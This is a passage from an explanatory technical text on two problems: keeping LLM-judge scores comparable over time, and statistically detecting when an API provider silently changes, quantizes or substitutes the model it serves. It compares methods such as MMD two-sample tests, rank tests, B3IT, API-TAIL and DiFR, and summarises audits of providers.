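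Suppose the company's customers start asking about a new subscription, and the judge often marks correct answers about it as wrong. The anchors are all about older products, so their scores stay the same while the average for live answers falls. Under Li's rule, the company would wrongly conclude that the assistant had got worse. To find the cause, people need to score a fresh sample of live answers so that the company can compare their scores with the judge's. If the people also find more wrong answers, the assistant has probably got worse. If they don't, the judge is failing on the new questions.

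Kleinkop and colleagues tested whether regular changes to the judge's prompt could restore agreement. They arranged online-shop conversations, which people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation, in streams of 500 turns with an abrupt change in the distribution of human scores after turn 214. At set points, an automatic procedure revised the prompt using the human scores seen so far.

Revising the prompt helped, but it could also fit the judge too closely to past cases. In one group of streams, a procedure that rewrote the scoring criteria for a GPT-5.4-nano judge made the judge's error 58% lower than with the original prompt just before the change, 12% higher just after it, and 25% lower by the end. Revising the prompt whenever recent errors grew too large, instead of on a schedule, reduced the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 on a scale from 1 to 5.

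These experiments used one set of conversations and supplied a human score immediately after every turn. A company would have fewer human scores, they would arrive later, and some would be wrong.

Each revision of the judge's prompt also changes the scoring specification, so a revision that improves the measurement of current cases may make their scores incomparable with earlier ones. Keeping the judge fixed allows comparison over time, but it may measure new cases badly. The company can reduce this problem by revising the prompt only on announced dates, raising the version number each time, and having the revised judge score the anchors and stored outputs before it scores anything new.

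## Statistical tests for a changed model behind an API

Anchor scores can stay steady even after a provider replaces the judge, and they don't measure the systems being judged. If assistant A runs on a model hosted by another firm, its correctness may fall because that firm has changed the model. The company can't download the model's parameters to hash them, so it has to infer such a change from the text the model returns.

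Providers change what they serve, sometimes by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Other changes save money. Quantization, for example, does so by rounding a model's parameters to fewer bits, perhaps 4 instead of 16.

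### A trusted copy or earlier answers

With an open model, the company can download the parameters, check their hash and run its own copy. It can then compare the provider's answers with the copy's to see whether the provider serves the model it advertises.

With a closed model, the company can only compare today's answers with answers it collected earlier from the same endpoint, the address at which a provider offers a particular model. This can reveal a change since the first collection, but not whether the provider was already serving the wrong model then. The company also has to start collecting answers before it suspects a change, because it can't collect the original model's answers from that endpoint after the provider has replaced it.

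A company that buys a closed model through a reseller can check it against a trusted endpoint, such as the developer's own. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims* (Miao, 2026) compares the two endpoints' replies to five fixed prompts, using 250 requests to the reseller. The method detected most substitutions among 16 models, but it can also flag a reseller that has only overridden some settings.

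### Comparing two sets of answers

A single answer proves little, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole distributions of answers. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the API gives it. The null hypothesis is that the two are equal for every prompt and answer:

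P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

The user collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and measures how far apart the two sets are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This requires a kernel k, a function that returns a higher number the more similar two answers are. For one prompt,

MMD = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

If the two distributions are the same, an API answer resembles the reference answers, on average, as much as the reference answers resemble each other, and the MMD is 0. Suppose the reference answers "yes" 80% of the time and "certainly" 20% of the time, while the API gives each answer half the time. Let k be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The average of k is 0.68 for two reference answers, 0.50 for two API answers and 0.50 for one of each, so the MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.18. The test averages the MMD over all prompts.

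Longer answers are rarely identical, so a kernel that counts only exact matches gets little information from a small sample. Gao, Liang and Guestrin use a string kernel related to the Hamming distance. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. Compared word by word, "the shop opens at nine" and "the shop opens at ten" match in four of five positions.

With this kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can't detect differences that only affect which tokens appear together. If the reference answers "red car" or "blue bus" half the time each, and the API answers "red bus" or "blue car" half the time each, the MMD is 0 although the two never give the same answer.

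Two samples from the same model also differ a little by chance, so the user needs a threshold, which a permutation test can set. The user pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, calculates the MMD between the groups and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 8 of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.008, and the user rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. With an open model, the user can instead draw many pairs of samples from the trusted copy and measure how much they differ.

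Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia passage to continue. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of the models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording by which a provider can later recognise its own text.)

The median combines very different results. For Llama 3.1 8B, the test always detected 4-bit quantization but detected 8-bit quantization only 8% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate. It was also weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit parameters. It was better at detecting further training. After Llama 3 8B had been trained for 42 steps on programming data, the test distinguished it from the original more than half the time, even though the test prompts were unrelated to programming.

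### One request per prompt

The rank-based uniformity test needs only one API answer per prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed it for open models because it relies on a local copy of the model (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025).

The user sends a prompt to the API once and to the local copy 100 times, then scores each of the 101 answers for how unusual its wording is. At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear in the answer. An answer whose tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0)/4 = 0.27.

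Next, the user ranks the API's answer among the local ones by score. If 62 of the 100 local answers score lower and 4 score the same, the user counts a random share of the ties, and the rank might be 0.64. If the API serves the same model, every rank between 0 and 1 is about equally likely. A changed model that often picks less likely words will produce too many ranks near 1.

The user repeats this for all n prompts, sorts the ranks from smallest to largest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

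ω² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here rᵢ is the i-th smallest rank, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would lie if the ranks were evenly spaced. The user raises an alarm if uniformly distributed ranks would give a value this large less than 5% of the time.

With 100 requests, the rank test covers 100 prompts, while a two-sample test with ten answers per prompt covers ten. The prompts can be ordinary customer questions. The rank test needs fewer API requests per prompt, but the local copy has to generate 10,000 answers.

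Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests at 100 API requests each. They varied the share of requests answered by a quantized version from none to all and averaged the detection rate over this range.

| Quantized model | Rank test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
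| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

False alarms alone would give about 0.05, so neither test is much use for detecting 8-bit quantization. The rank test did much better when a provider had added hidden instructions to each prompt, averaging 0.86 to 0.90.

### Prompts on the edge

Hundreds of requests per check are too many for a company that wants to monitor a closed model every hour. Chauvin and colleagues reduced the number to 15 with a method called B3IT. It uses prompts they call border inputs, for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its response with either of two words.

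A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the temperature T determines how strongly it favours the highest. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))

where the gap is the first token's lead in logits. In a tie, each token has a probability of 0.5. Suppose a tiny change in the parameters gives the first token a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only to 0.5025, and the user would need about 300,000 answers to detect the shift reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 0.99995, and a few answers are enough.

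A low temperature hides a small change in the model unless the top tokens are nearly tied. If the top token's logit leads the next by 2, the model picks that token every time at a temperature of 0.001, and it still does if the lead changes to 2.01. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally for small changes that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit when the top tokens are tied and falls to zero when one token leads.

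Exact ties are common on real servers, although in theory they should almost never occur. Rounding and slight variation in the arithmetic between runs probably cause them. To find ties, the user sends random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those whose first token varies. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

The user then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. At each later check, the user collects three answers per input and calculates how far the shares of the first tokens have moved from the reference. Even if the model is unchanged and both tokens are equally likely, all three answers to one input will start with the same token 25% of the time. This will happen on all five inputs in only about one check in a thousand.

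Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine small open models, which they changed by varying amounts through further training, deleting parameters or adding noise. By B3IT's measure, a randomly chosen changed model was further from its reference than an unchanged one 90% of the time. Hourly checks at this accuracy would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The two-sample test reached 61% at the same cost and 88% at $67 a year. When the change was a single step of further training, B3IT still reached 87%.

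Hourly checks need a very low false alarm rate. At 1%, the company would get about 88 false alarms a year. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored real endpoints, they therefore counted a change only if the distance had stayed low for at least four days and then stayed high for at least four more. This rule makes alarms more credible but delays them by days.

B3IT can't monitor an endpoint that hides the beginning of the model's output, as some endpoints for reasoning models do. The study left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so its results may not hold for the expensive models that a company might choose as judges.

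### Allowing for honest differences

Two honest providers can serve the same parameters with different temperatures, penalties for repeated words or default instructions. A test that uses a single reference may flag both. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to tolerate such differences while still detecting when another model answers only some of the requests.

Their method needs the returned text and a local copy of the open model. The copy reads each answer and calculates the surprisal of every token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. It compares this with the surprisal it would expect from its own choices:

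z = sum of (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(sum of the variances)

An answer that the copy could easily have written has a z near 0. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift the z values of all the answers together, so the method finds the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3, which another model may have written.

The alarm threshold comes from local answers under 16 to 19 honest settings. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it is 7 answers out of 200 with z above 3. If z followed a normal distribution exactly, fewer than one answer in 200 would exceed 3, so most of this allowance is for differences between honest settings.

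With 200 requests, API-TAIL wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary commercial endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When another model answered 10% of the requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

The exceptions were all deployments of Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the model under test. In one of them, which used long answers from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL detected the older model at most 7% of the time, even when that model answered a quarter of the requests. A company might want to detect an upgrade or rollback between similar releases like these.

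Mei and colleagues also set the thresholds of the two-sample and rank tests high enough to tolerate the same honest settings. Neither test then detected any of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison. Mei and colleagues used adapted versions of the tests and had developed a competing method, but the result still shows how much power a test can lose when its user accepts more kinds of honest variation. Tolerating too few kinds can cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left the penalty settings out of the calibration, API-TAIL flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time.

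### Replaying the random choices

A model's random choices come from a random number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check an answer token by token. The user runs a trusted copy of the model on the provider's answer and calculates which token the copy would have produced at each point with the same seed. In the paper's tests, more than 98% of the tokens matched.

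Where the tokens differ, the method measures how much higher the copy scores its own token than the server's. A tiny gap suggests rounding error, and a large one suggests a different model or setting. Averaged over 300 tokens, these gaps almost perfectly separated models with 4-bit parameters from correct ones. The method needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a smaller change, in which the server rounded only the model's working memory of the text to 8 bits.

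The user needs the model's parameters, the provider's sampling procedure and a way to set the seed. Token selection isn't random at temperature 0, so the user can check those answers without a seed, but this doesn't verify answers at other temperatures. A second version, Activation-DiFR, can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. The provider must send a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, and the method can't verify that the provider chose the tokens correctly.

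The table compares the methods. "Open copy" means a local copy of an open model.

| Method | Access to the API | Reference | Needed per check | Detected in tests | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Text | Open copy or earlier answers | About 250 requests | 4-bit quantization, watermarks, further training, other models | 16-bit and some 8-bit quantization |
| Rank test | Text | Open copy | 100 requests | 4-bit quantization, hidden instructions, further training, other models | Most 8-bit quantization |
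| B3IT | First token, near temperature 0 | Earlier answers | 15 requests | Very small parameter changes | Endpoints with no border inputs or with hidden reasoning |
| API-TAIL | Text | Open copy | 200 requests | Another model answering 10% of requests | A similar earlier release, 4-bit quantization in short answers |
| Token-DiFR | Text and seed, or temperature 0 | Open copy | 300 to 5,000 tokens | Quantization, wrong seed or temperature | Very small changes, if the reference covers several types of GPU |
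| Activation-DiFR | Internal values from the provider | Open copy | 2 to 20 tokens | Quantization | Errors in choosing tokens |

The company could monitor a closed judge with B3IT and check an open one with Token-DiFR or the rank test. None of these methods is secure against a provider that deliberately tries to pass. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, haven't tested theirs against a provider that knows how it works.

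### What audits of providers have found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the two-sample test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published parameters at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that alter the outputs.

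The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and says that no audited provider learned of the research before publication. The models are now outdated, so the results are mainly evidence that undisclosed differences were common.

Later audits suggest that the problem persists, though their rates aren't comparable because their endpoints were chosen differently. In 2025, both the rank test and the two-sample test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at the providers Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers, known as shadow APIs, and found that many served a different model from the one they advertised. Answers from one endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

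Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who kept using the old name and didn't read the changelog could have mistaken this documented change for a silent one. Two more of the eight may have a similar explanation.

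An intermediary can also make a model appear to have changed by sending requests to a different provider. To avoid this, *KBF* (2026), which tests another way of identifying models, fixes the provider and turns off automatic rerouting while it collects its reference answers.

### From an alarm to a score

A statistical test can detect a change in wording that has no effect on any score. If the assistant starts opening its answers with "Sure", the two-sample test will detect the change even though just as many answers are right. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The MMD accounted for only 39% of the variation. Some pairs had a large MMD but nearly the same accuracy, often because both failed almost every problem in different ways.

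The two-sample test can detect differences smaller than a word. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the test raised an alarm every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

Harmless hardware changes can also raise alarms, because they alter rounding errors, which can make identical parameters give different answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times to the same Qwen model at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers.

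Zhu and colleagues measured the effect by running the same three models on two types of GPU. The two-sample test raised a false alarm in 8% to 14% of trials, instead of the intended 5%, and the rank test in 6% to 9%. At a 14% false-alarm rate, twelve monthly checks would produce at least one false alarm in 84% of years.

The company can reduce these alarms by collecting reference answers from several types of hardware, but this makes small changes harder to detect. Using their standard score and a reference that covered two types of GPU, Karvonen and colleagues could no longer reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one Qwen model. Changing the serving software altered this model's outputs about as much as rounding its working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide whether to accept such a difference.

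Changing the serving software can also change scores, even when the model's parameters stay the same. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same open models with five serving programs, keeping the parameters, settings and hardware constant. The choice of program alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. The company therefore can't dismiss an alarm just because the provider says it changed only its servers.

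The next step after an alarm depends on which model has changed. If the judge has changed, the company should score the anchor items again, because only they show whether its verdicts have shifted and by how much. If the model behind assistant A has changed, the company should ask A the 100 questions again and grade the answers with the unchanged scorers. A drop in correctness larger than chance would explain is then a real decline in A. If the scores are steady, the company can record the date of the alarm and leave the composite unchanged.

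The regular anchor checks are still necessary when a test detects no change, because one that uses random short prompts or encyclopedia passages may miss a change only in how the judge grades questions about refunds.
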